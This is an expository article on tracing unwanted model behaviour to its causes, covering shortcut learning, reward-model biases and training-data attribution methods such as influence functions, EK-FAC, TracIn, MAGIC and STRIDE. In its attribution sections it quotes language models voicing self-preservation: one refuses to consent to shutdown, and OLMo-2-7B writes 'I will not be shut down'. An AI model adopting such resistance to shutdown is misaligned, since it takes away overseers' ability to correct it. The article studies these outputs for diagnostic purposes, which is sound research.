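# Finding the Cause of a Model's Unwanted Behaviour Before Retraining It

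## Unwanted cues, their possible causes and the choice of a fix

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs on a set of examples come close to the ones its developers want. Often more than one rule would produce those outputs, and the model may learn one that nobody intended. For example, an image classifier can recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Developers who discover such a failure can train the model on more data straight away, or they can first look for the cause and choose the next round of training to suit it. Looking for the cause takes extra work, and it is an open question how often the benefits justify it.

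A *cue* is a feature of inputs, or of rewarded outputs, that training has tied to a behaviour. It is unwanted if the developers did not mean it to affect that behaviour. Unwanted cues often come from a *spurious correlation*, an association between the cue and the right answer that holds for most training examples but not all. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word *shortcut* for a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. Learning such a rule is called *shortcut learning*. Animal psychologists call it unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues give the example of laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. Other names include simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic.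 Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one name rarely cite those who use another.

### How training ties a cue to a behaviour

A large language model typically goes through three stages of training. In pretraining it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that pretraining maximises as

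$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Any regularity that makes the next token easier to guess raises this sum, whether or not anyone would want it in a finished product. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what comes out. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with no later training, gets a half-finished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the right name and then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and assorted calendar facts.

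Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of sum, but only over the tokens of a response, given a prompt. The developers now choose the prompts and the responses to imitate. But they choose whole prompts and responses, so the data also include the vocabulary of the questions and the layout of the answers, along with whatever the developers meant to teach.

Reinforcement learning (RL) offers no response to imitate. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In GRPO, a common algorithm, a response with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

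$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

computed over all responses to the same prompt. As Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, set out, every token of the response shares this one number. A turn of phrase that happens to sit in the better responses therefore gets the same push as the reasoning that earned the score. On mathematics the score can come from an automatic check of the answer. For most other tasks it comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and Lambert calls such a signal a proxy at best.

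### A worked example: birds and backgrounds

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, and collects 100 photos of each. The background is water in 95 of the waterbird photos and 5 of the landbird photos, and land in the rest. These proportions match those in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by pasting cut-out birds onto landscape photos (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives the 95% figure for both kinds of bird. Now consider a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the picture shows water.

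| Photos | Background fits the bird | Background misleads | Rule's accuracy overall | Rule's accuracy on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 0% |
| Plus 200 drawn the same way | 380 | 20 | 95% | 0% |
| Plus 200 exceptions instead | 190 | 210 | 47.5% | 0% |

The overall figure of 95% looks like success, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group when the test photos are sorted by label and cue (here four groups: each kind of bird on each background). The background rule's worst-group accuracy is zero whichever photos are added, but the added photos can change how much overall accuracy a classifier loses by using the rule. With the original 200 photos, a classifier that looked at the bird could beat the rule by at most 5 percentage points. Doubling the data in the same proportions leaves that margin unchanged,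 while adding 200 exceptions raises it to 52.5 points.

The third row also has slightly too many added exceptions. Adding 180 would have balanced the numbers and made the background uninformative. With 200, the reversed rule, that water means landbird, is right 52.5% of the time.

Adding data without a diagnosis can still make a shortcut less accurate, because the new data may come from a different source. If the extra 200 photos came from a collection in which half the birds sat on the unusual background, the rule's score would drop to 72.5%, even if nobody knew why. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this. They say that even very large and varied real-world datasets usually still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

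This arithmetic describes the pressure the data put on a model, but a real network can also memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard networks correctly classified every exception in the Waterbirds training set but only 60% of new photos in the worst group.

### Four possible causes

In the bird example, anyone can find the cause by counting the photos. A developer with a misbehaving model usually has several possible causes to consider, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

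A small number of training examples may cause the unwanted behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its fine-tuning data included about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with a response that corrected the false premise. The model had learned to respond to this form of question with a correction, even when the premise was true.

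The reward may also favour the cue. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored responses containing those words above other responses to the same task. The fault was in the scoring, so a search for badly written example responses would probably not have found it.

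A correlation can also run through the whole dataset without any single example being wrong. All 200 bird photos, for instance, are labelled correctly. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. In Tülu 3's data the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and Murray and colleagues observed the model answering formally worded questions with code that nobody had requested. Such a correlation differs from a small set of bad examples only in degree, but the difference affects the choice of fix, because removing one gull on water, or even ten, has almost no effect.

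The remaining possible cause is missing coverage, where later training doesn't address the situations in which an earlier habit shows, so the habit stays. RL is prone to this because the model learns only from responses it produces. Wang and Chen followed a small language model, OLMo2-1B, through 210 steps of RL on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of responses containing phrases that tend to precede failure, such as "let's recheck", stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. So few responses recovered after such a phrase that RL had little to reinforce. Because the phrases themselves are common in the text the model had already seen, Wang and Chen interpret the missing coverage as a lack of training on what should follow them.

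One of these causes can lead to another. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of the human judgements used to train several reward models. Where only one of two responses used list formatting, the annotators had chosen that one 65.5% of the time. Reward models trained on such data relied on surface features far more than people do. Averaged over length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with those of human judges on the same test pairs. A correlation in the training data had become a reward that favours a cue. In the goblin case, the rewarded habit also entered the training data, because OpenAI reused model outputs for fine-tuning, and by GPT-5.5 that data contained many goblins. Both the reward and the data can defensibly be called the cause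 of that model's habit, and removing the reward alone might not have ended it, because the examples would have remained.

### The fixes that each cause suggests

If a few examples cause the behaviour, one fix is to delete them; another is to keep them and add examples of the opposite kind. Murray and colleagues tried both on the invention questions, and each reduced the denials of true facts.

Deleting examples makes less sense when the correlation runs through the whole dataset. The usual remedy is to rebalance the groups. With the bird photos, discarding examples until all four groups are equal leaves only 20 of the 200. Repeating the rare photos instead means showing each one 19 times, which encourages memorisation. The developer can avoid both problems by adding counterfactual examples, which are copies of existing examples that differ only in the cue, such as the same gull in front of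 a forest. Another option is to keep the data as it is and change the training objective so that performance on the worst group counts for more than average performance.

If the reward is at fault, the developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did, or repair the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated pairs of responses in which one had more of the unwanted feature, labelled that one as worse, and trained the reward model further on these pairs. Its disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, so most of the problem remained. Such repairs can overshoot too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested recent reward models whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long answers. They found that several now penalised length so strongly that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

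Fein and colleagues intervene on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They estimate a direction in those numbers that corresponds to the cue and subtract it, without retraining. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but biases towards flattery and the style of particular language models were harder to reduce. Work on internal representations can also be combined with changes to the data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods on medical images and got the best results by combining data rebalancing with training that separates the cue from the relevant features internally.

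When the cause is missing coverage, there is no data to delete, so the fix is to add examples of the neglected situations. Generic data, meaning additional training data chosen without using the diagnosis, is most likely to help in this case, because a broad enough sample may contain the missing examples. It is much less likely to help when the cause is a flawed reward, because the next round of RL will bring the cue back.

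### Why a successful fix leaves two questions open

If the developer adds the 200 exceptions and worst-group accuracy goes up, the improvement doesn't show whether the diagnosis was correct, or whether acting on it achieved more than the same effort would have without the diagnosis.

A fix can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. If the developer had blamed the colour blue when the classifier was responding to water, the remedy would have been much the same, namely photos of waterbirds in forests and landbirds by lakes. Blue and water appear together in such photos, so the failure shrinks whichever of the two the model was using. The mistake does no harm until somebody relies on it, for example by tinting the water grey in the next dataset and expecting the problem not to return. When a developer applies several fixes at once, it is just as hard to tell which one worked. OpenAI retired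 the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and, for its coding product, added an instruction against goblins. If the goblins disappear, any of the four measures may be the reason.

Testing a diagnosis requires changing only the suspected cause. A researcher can alter one feature of an input and see whether the output changes, or delete the suspected training examples and retrain the model. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less, can suggest which examples to test.

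The question about effort calls for a *matched control*, a run with the same pipeline and the same budget as the targeted one but without the diagnosis. In the bird table, the 200 photos drawn the same way are the control for the 200 exceptions. Wang and Chen built a control of this kind for language models. They searched pretraining text for passages containing the phrases that precede failure, trained the model on 35 million tokens of it, and then ran RL. The control went through the identical steps with passages found by neutral phrases such as "step 1". If $A$ stands for final accuracy, the total gain splits into two parts:

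$$A_{\text{targeted}}-A_{\text{none}}=(A_{\text{control}}-A_{\text{none}})+(A_{\text{targeted}}-A_{\text{control}})$$

Only the last bracket, the targeted run's accuracy minus the control's, measures what the diagnosis contributed. For the released version of OLMo2-1B on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 59.3% with no extra training, 60.0% for the control and 60.6% for the targeted run. The control gained 0.7 points without targeting, so only 0.6 of the targeted run's 1.3-point gain came with the targeting. A developer who compared only 59.3 with 60.6 would have credited the diagnosis with the full 1.3 points. Repeated runs differed by about a point, so the 0.6 could be chance in this setting, though the targeted run's lead over the control was wider in some of the other settings. Similarly, in image classification, Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmarks in which ordinary training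 sometimes matched or beat methods designed to remove spurious correlations.

Beating the control does not prove the diagnosis right either. Wang and Chen's targeted training did better than the control, but the small model then wrote its "let's recheck" phrases more often and recovered from them hardly more often than before. They concede that the gain "cannot be attributed to the diagnosed states alone". A fix can also fail when the diagnosis is right. Fein and colleagues showed that reward models favour flattery, but subtracting a direction did not remove that preference.

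## What influence functions calculate, and what they leave out

The most direct way to test whether a training example affects a behaviour is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two models. This is easy with 200 bird photos. But a language model learns from many millions of text passages, and a single pretraining run can cost millions of dollars, so repeating the run for each example is impractical. An influence function instead estimates the effect of deleting an example with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how strongly single observations affect an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to apply them to modern machine-learning models. Most later methods of *training data attribution*, which estimate how much each training example contributed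 to a behaviour, either approximate the same calculation or try to avoid it.

### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ is a number that grows as the model does worse on example $z$. The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L$, has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The *Hessian*, $\nabla^2 L$, is a square table with a row and a column for every parameter, and it gives the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If the average loss is a bowl, the gradient is the slope at one spot and the Hessian describes how sharply the sides curve.

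Koh and Liang give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Let $\Delta$ be the shift $\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. For a small shift, each gradient is roughly its old value plus the curvature times $\Delta$. The old value of $\nabla R$ was zero, because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum too. That leaves an equation with the solution

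$$\Delta\approx-\left[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right]^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\,\epsilon$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the second term in the bracket becomes negligible beside $H$. Dropping it and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Giving a training example extra weight moves the parameters towards values that fit that example better. The inverse Hessian scales this movement, making it larger in directions where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply.

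The developer cares about behaviour rather than parameters, so the last step brings in a test input that shows the failure. By the chain rule, the effect on its loss is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

or minus the test gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the training gradient. Deleting $z$ takes away its weight of $1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. A negative $\mathcal{I}$ marks an example that helps the model with this test input. Sign conventions differ, though. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) a positive score means that deleting the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

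Influence functions capture effects that a simpler search for training examples resembling the test input would miss, as Koh and Liang show. They trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for one test image, a 7. Leaving out the Hessian made every training 7 appear helpful and every 1 harmful. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because the model represented them very differently from the test image. The scores also depend on the training gradient, which is large for examples the model fits badly, so outliers and wrongly labelled examples tend to get high scores.

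### A case small enough to check

Suppose the model is a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, and the data are the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). With the loss $\frac12(y-\theta x)^2$, the best slope is $\sum xy/\sum x^2=10/6$, or 1.667.

The line predicts 3.333 at $x=2$, where the observed value is 4. The gradient for the third point is $-x(y-\theta x)=-2\times0.667=-1.333$. Each point's second derivative is $x^2$, so $H=(1+1+4)/3=2$. The slope therefore changes at a rate of $1.333/2=0.667$ per unit of weight on the third point, and deleting one of three points corresponds to $\epsilon=-\frac13$. The formula predicts a change of −0.22, which has the right sign but is only a third of the actual change. The two remaining points lie exactly on the line $y=x$, so deleting the third lowers the slope to 1, a change of −0.67.

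The term that the derivation dropped accounts for the whole gap. For the third point $\nabla^2L$ is 4, so the bracket should be $2-\frac43=\frac23$ rather than 2. Putting that back into the earlier expression gives

$$\Delta=-\frac{1}{2/3}\times(-1.333)\times\left(-\frac13\right)=-0.67$$

The short formula treats the bowl as keeping its shape when the point goes, although this point supplied two thirds of the curvature. Statisticians call that share the point's *leverage*, $h=x^2/\sum x^2$. In a least-squares fit like this one the true change equals the predicted change divided by $1-h$, which here multiplies it by three. The points with less leverage come out better:

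| Deleted | Leverage | Predicted change in slope | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the (1, 1) points | 1/6 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Both (1, 1) points | 2/6 | +0.22 | +0.33 |
| The (2, 4) point | 4/6 | −0.22 | −0.67 |

In a dataset of millions, an ordinary example has tiny leverage, so this error hardly matters when a developer wants to delete just one. It does matter when the developer wants to delete a large group.

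Estimating the change in test loss from the change in parameters can add a further error. For a test input $x=3$ whose correct answer is 6, the fitted line predicts 5, giving a loss of 0.5. The formula predicts that deleting the third point raises this loss by 0.67. The actual rise is 4, because the prediction drops to 3 and the loss grows with the square of the error.

### Scaling the calculation up with EK-FAC

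For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid constructing this matrix by using an iterative method to find $H^{-1}$ times the test gradient. They then multiply the result by the gradient of every training example. Each iteration takes about as much computation as computing one gradient, but the method can need thousands of iterations and must be rerun for each new test input.

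EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, greatly reduces the computation needed for that step. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that has no negative curvature, and they treat the network's layers as independent, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix. Within a block, they also treat the layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs, so two small matrices can replace one very large one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The method uses the small matrices to choose a set of directions, then measures the curvature along each one separately,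 which corrects some of the error from assuming that inputs and gradients are independent. A *damping* constant, added to every curvature value, keeps almost flat directions from producing enormous scores.

This fitting happens once per model. After that, most of the work is computing the training gradients, which for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. A keyword search can narrow the candidates to the 10,000 passages that share the most words with the query, but it misses passages related only in meaning. They also compressed the gradients of many queries until hundreds fit in memory, so that each training gradient could be compared with all of them. With this second method they scanned at least 10 million passages, still only a fraction of the corpus.

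One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the human crew to stay. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were unrelated to its meaning.

The scores cover only the multilayer perceptron layers, with the attention layers held fixed, and only pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore read them as evidence of how the model became able to give a response, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. The same mathematics applies to supervised fine-tuning data, the source of several of the unwanted cues described earlier, but pretraining scores can't be used to diagnose a fine-tuning failure.

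### Gradient similarity, projections and repeated training

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the Hessian out. When plain gradient descent takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, and the test loss falls by about

$$\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints saved during training. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but it counts each step's effect as if it lasted to the end of training, although later steps may have undone it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes common variants. One scales every gradient to the same length so that examples with large gradients don't dominate, and another adjusts the gradients for Adam, the optimiser used to train most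 language models.

A gradient has one entry for each model parameter, so gradients are hard to store. TRAK, from Park and colleagues (2023), multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which makes it much shorter while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the shortened gradients, so a small matrix can replace the Hessian. It averages over $k$ models or checkpoints to reduce noise.

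Datamodels don't use derivatives. Ilyas, Park and colleagues, who proposed them in 2022, train many models on random subsets of the data and record how each behaves on the test input. They then fit a regression that predicts this behaviour from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. The scores are based on real retraining, which requires too much compute for large language models.

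These tools produce different lists of suspect training examples. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, ranked the training examples moderately alike. Agreement was low between methods that used different kinds, such as gradients and word overlap, and it varied with the task. The examples a developer finds at the top of one ranking therefore depend partly on the choice of tool.

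### Differentiating the whole training run

All the formulas so far use the model at only one or a few moments in training. Training is a long chain of steps, each of which takes the current parameters and a batch of examples and returns new parameters. In principle, one can differentiate the final result through this whole chain with respect to every example's weight. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this for large models. It starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backwards. At each step it calculates how much the weights of the examples in that batch contributed, and then how the test loss depended on the parameters one step earlier. Adding up the contributions over all steps gives the influence function.

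A simple implementation would save the model after every step, which takes far too much storage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) gives an algorithm that holds only about $\log T$ states at a time for $T$ training steps and recomputes the others when it needs them, which takes about $T\log T$ additional steps. The paper applied the algorithm to models of up to 2 billion parameters.

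MAGIC requires training to be deterministic, with the same starting parameters and order of examples every time. Training must also be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but this ignores the influence of the data used before that point.

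Researchers judge such methods by the *linear datamodeling score*. They delete random parts of the training data, retrain, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss. A score of 1 means the method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means no relation between the two rankings. When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted 1% of a small image classifier's training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods scored about 0.25.

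MAGIC computes the influence function exactly, but the influence function is still a straight-line forecast. For the three-point fit above, trained to its minimum, MAGIC would also predict −0.22. It does so well on the image classifier because deleting a random 1% of the data is a small change. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, found that MAGIC's score on a similar classifier fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data deleted to 0.78 with 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the score stayed above 0.99 at both sizes. Perhaps the straight-line forecast is more accurate for a short fine-tuning run from a fixed starting point, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure.

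Each test input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues use fewer passes by running them on mixtures of test inputs and estimating the individual scores from the results. With 50 passes for 500 inputs, the classifier's score at 1% fell from 0.91 to 0.34. A developer can run the full calculation for one clear failure, but may not have enough compute to do so for a long list of failures. A developer can also combine many test inputs into a single measurement. *GUILD* (2026) does this for robots, using MAGIC to estimate how changing the weight of each recorded demonstration would affect overall performance in the setting where the robot will work.

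Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to imitate subset training without doing any. They divide the training data into overlapping subsets and leave the model itself frozen. For each subset they fit a small correction to the model's outputs, computed from its internal activations, which improves predictions on that subset and disturbs the others as little as possible. Applying each correction to a test input gives a list of changes in loss, $y$. If $M$ records which examples belong to which subset, the scores $w$ should satisfy

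$$y\approx Mw$$

Dagli and colleagues' largest setting has 11.4 million examples and only 1,000 subsets, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. STRIDE selects one in which almost all scores are zero, on the assumption that only a few examples (about 50, in their illustration) matter to any one prediction.

Findings from Grosse and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption. In their scan with a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Even in a set of only 5 million passages, the top 1% is 50,000 passages. On pretraining data, STRIDE achieved a correlation of between 0.16 and 0.18, which is weak but better than the other methods Dagli and colleagues tested.

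| Method | Work done once | Work for each new test input | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Fitting the curvature matrices | A pass over the candidate gradients, which many inputs can share | Small change near the trained model; independent layers |
| TracIn | Saving checkpoints | Gradient products at every checkpoint | Curvature is unimportant; each step's effect lasts |
| TRAK | $k$ gradients for every training example | $k$ gradients | The network behaves like a linear model |
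| Datamodels | Many training runs on random subsets | A regression | Effects of examples add up |
| MAGIC | One smooth, deterministic training run | Three to five times the cost of training | The change in the data is small |
| STRIDE | Fitting the corrections for all subsets | Applying the corrections, then a sparse regression | Effects add up; few examples matter |

STRIDE took 9.9 hours in total on one GPU for 500 test inputs and a model with 1.38 billion parameters. MAGIC is the fastest of the accurate methods for a single test input. It took about 15 minutes on the image classifier, where Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC's running time rises in proportion to the number of inputs, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant.

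### Where the formula departs from retraining

The derivation assumed that the loss was bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training had reached that point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence scores and the results of real retraining into five parts and measured each.

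A network's loss can be about equally low at many different sets of parameters, and retraining from scratch may end at a different one. The formula describes only movement away from the current parameters. This helps explain the high correlation of 0.86 that Koh and Liang reported early on between predicted and actual changes for a small neural network. After deleting each training example, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch.

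Damping also adds to the gap, because it holds the parameters near their current values. Stopping training before the minimum, as developers usually do, adds to it too. If training resumes without an example, the model changes partly because the example is gone and partly because it has trained for longer. Bae and colleagues regard the second change as a nuisance, and suggest that influence scores may be more useful than retraining insofar as they exclude it. These three parts accounted for most of the gap. The other two, the straight-line approximation and errors in handling the inverse Hessian, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks Bae and colleagues studied.

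"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" concludes that influence functions are good at estimating how a model would change if it moved away from fitting one example while keeping its other predictions close to the present ones, which is different from retraining it from scratch without that example. That estimate may be more relevant to a developer who intends to fine-tune the existing model. It is a poorer guide to what happens if the next model is trained from the beginning on cleaned data. Grosse and colleagues interpret influence functions the same way, and expect their scores to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training.

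Chance sets another limit. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of examples differ. If $f$ is the behaviour after retraining and $\hat f$ the prediction, Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\text{Var}(f)$$

The last term does not depend on the data, so no attribution method can reduce it. MAGIC removes it by fixing the randomness, so its results apply to one particular model. A developer who will train the next version with a new random seed needs to average the results over several such models.

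Adding up the predicted effects of removing single examples can give the wrong total for a group, even when each prediction is right. In the table of deletions, removing one (1, 1) point raises the slope by 0.13, so removing two should raise it by 0.27, but the actual increase is 0.33. Koh and Liang acknowledge the problem and leave open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as all patients from one hospital. The problem applies to most unwanted cues, since they come from hundreds or thousands of examples.

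Redundancy is the extreme case. For nine copies of the point (1, 1) and a single point (1, 0), the best slope is 0.9. Deleting one copy lowers it by 0.011, close to the formula's prediction of 0.010. Deleting all nine lowers it by 0.9, ten times the 0.09 that their scores add up to. Checking the copies one at a time, even by real retraining, would therefore make each look unimportant. The lone (1, 0) point has a score of 0.09 in size, nine times that of any copy, so sorting by size would rank it above the nine points that produced the slope. Sorting by signed score avoids this, because the lone point lowers the slope, whereas the copies raise it.

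Language models seem closer to the nine copies than to the single decisive example. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the response by about 2.7. None of the eight queries for which they plotted the distribution had a passage that strong, and values above 0.1 were rare. They infer that the model learned each response from many passages together. It therefore makes sense for a developer to treat high-scoring examples as a sample of the suspected group, use what they have in common to find the rest, and test deleting the whole group at once.

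### What a score leaves open about the example

Every score discussed so far estimates the effect of giving an example more or less weight. Each score is a single number for the whole example, not one for each of its features. For instance, one classifier could respond only to water and another only to the colour blue, each through a single parameter. If every training and test photo contains either both features or neither, the two classifiers have the same gradient on every photo and the same Hessian. Their influence scores are therefore identical, even though they would disagree about a grey lake. A better approximation of the Hessian would not distinguish the two classifiers.

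Nor does the score for deleting an example determine what rewriting it would do. Koh and Liang give a separate formula for replacing $z$ with an edited version $z'$, in which the parameters shift by about

$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big)$$

The deletion score uses only the gradient of the old example, while this formula also uses the gradient of the new one. In the three-point fit, changing (2, 4) to (2, 2) lowers the slope by 0.67, and changing it to (2, 6) raises it by 0.67. The formula predicts both changes exactly because neither edit changes $x$, and so the curvature stays the same. The predicted effect of deletion is −0.22 for either replacement.

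So the mathematics can deal with features if the developer supplies the edit, and when the features have names, it can even suggest an edit. Koh and Liang altered a set of hospital data so that three of the four young children in it had been readmitted. They then trained a model on 127 named features to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. For a child whom the model misjudged, those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Differentiating the influence scores with respect to the four children's features showed that the "child" feature contributed a lot to the scores.

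Text has no such list, and the nearest substitute is to divide a passage's score among its tokens, as Grosse and colleagues do. They warn that the gradient at one token also reflects the tokens before and after it, so a high value can fall on a punctuation mark where the network gathers information from the whole sentence. They could also make little sense of which tokens had positive values and which had negative ones.

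Tracing an output to a training document can leave open what, if anything, the model learned from it. Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued with "not be shut down. I will not be silenced." STRIDE traced this to legal advice about a US government shutdown, which tells federal contractors to keep working until they receive a written order to stop. The model may have picked up the word "shutdown", the advice to keep working, or neither, since STRIDE's scores correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Deleting the document would not distinguish between the first two possibilities, but replacing it with versions that change only the word or only the advice could.

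The behaviour must also be expressed as a number before its influences can be calculated. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of one response. A habit such as correcting true statements covers many possible responses, and a training example can raise the probability of one wording without making the habit more common. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give three explanations for poor results on fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. One is a related mismatch, in that changes in parameters, which the formula relies on, need not correspond to changes in what a model does. The other two are errors in the inverse Hessian and doubt about whether fine-tuning had converged.

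Some causes lie outside the training examples. If a reward favours goblins, the model learns the habit from its own outputs, and changing the weight of one output would alter those that came after it. The derivation above doesn't account for this, and Dagli and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open problem for STRIDE. When the cause is a gap in the training data, there is also no example to find. The formula can still help a developer choose new data, because it needs only an example's gradient and can therefore score candidates before they are added to the training set.

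## Tests with a known answer: do attribution tools find the right cause?

A developer usually can't tell whether an attribution tool has identified the right training examples, because nobody knows what caused the failure. Researchers get around this by planting a cause. For example, they mix 250 harmful examples into 4,750 harmless ones, fine-tune a model on the mixture, confirm that it now misbehaves, and check whether the tool ranks the 250 first. A variant uses ordinary data labelled for the relevant property, such as whether a sentence contains a certain grammatical construction.

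A test with a planted cause is easier for a tool than the linear datamodeling score, because the tool doesn't have to predict how much each deletion would change the model. The test also needs only one or two training runs, while the datamodeling score can require hundreds, so researchers can run it on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Measuring a ranking

*Precision at k* is the share of the top $k$ examples that belong to the planted group, and *recall at k* is the share of the planted group that appears in the top $k$. If a dataset contains 10 planted examples and 4 of them are in the top 50, precision at 50 is 8% and recall at 50 is 40%.

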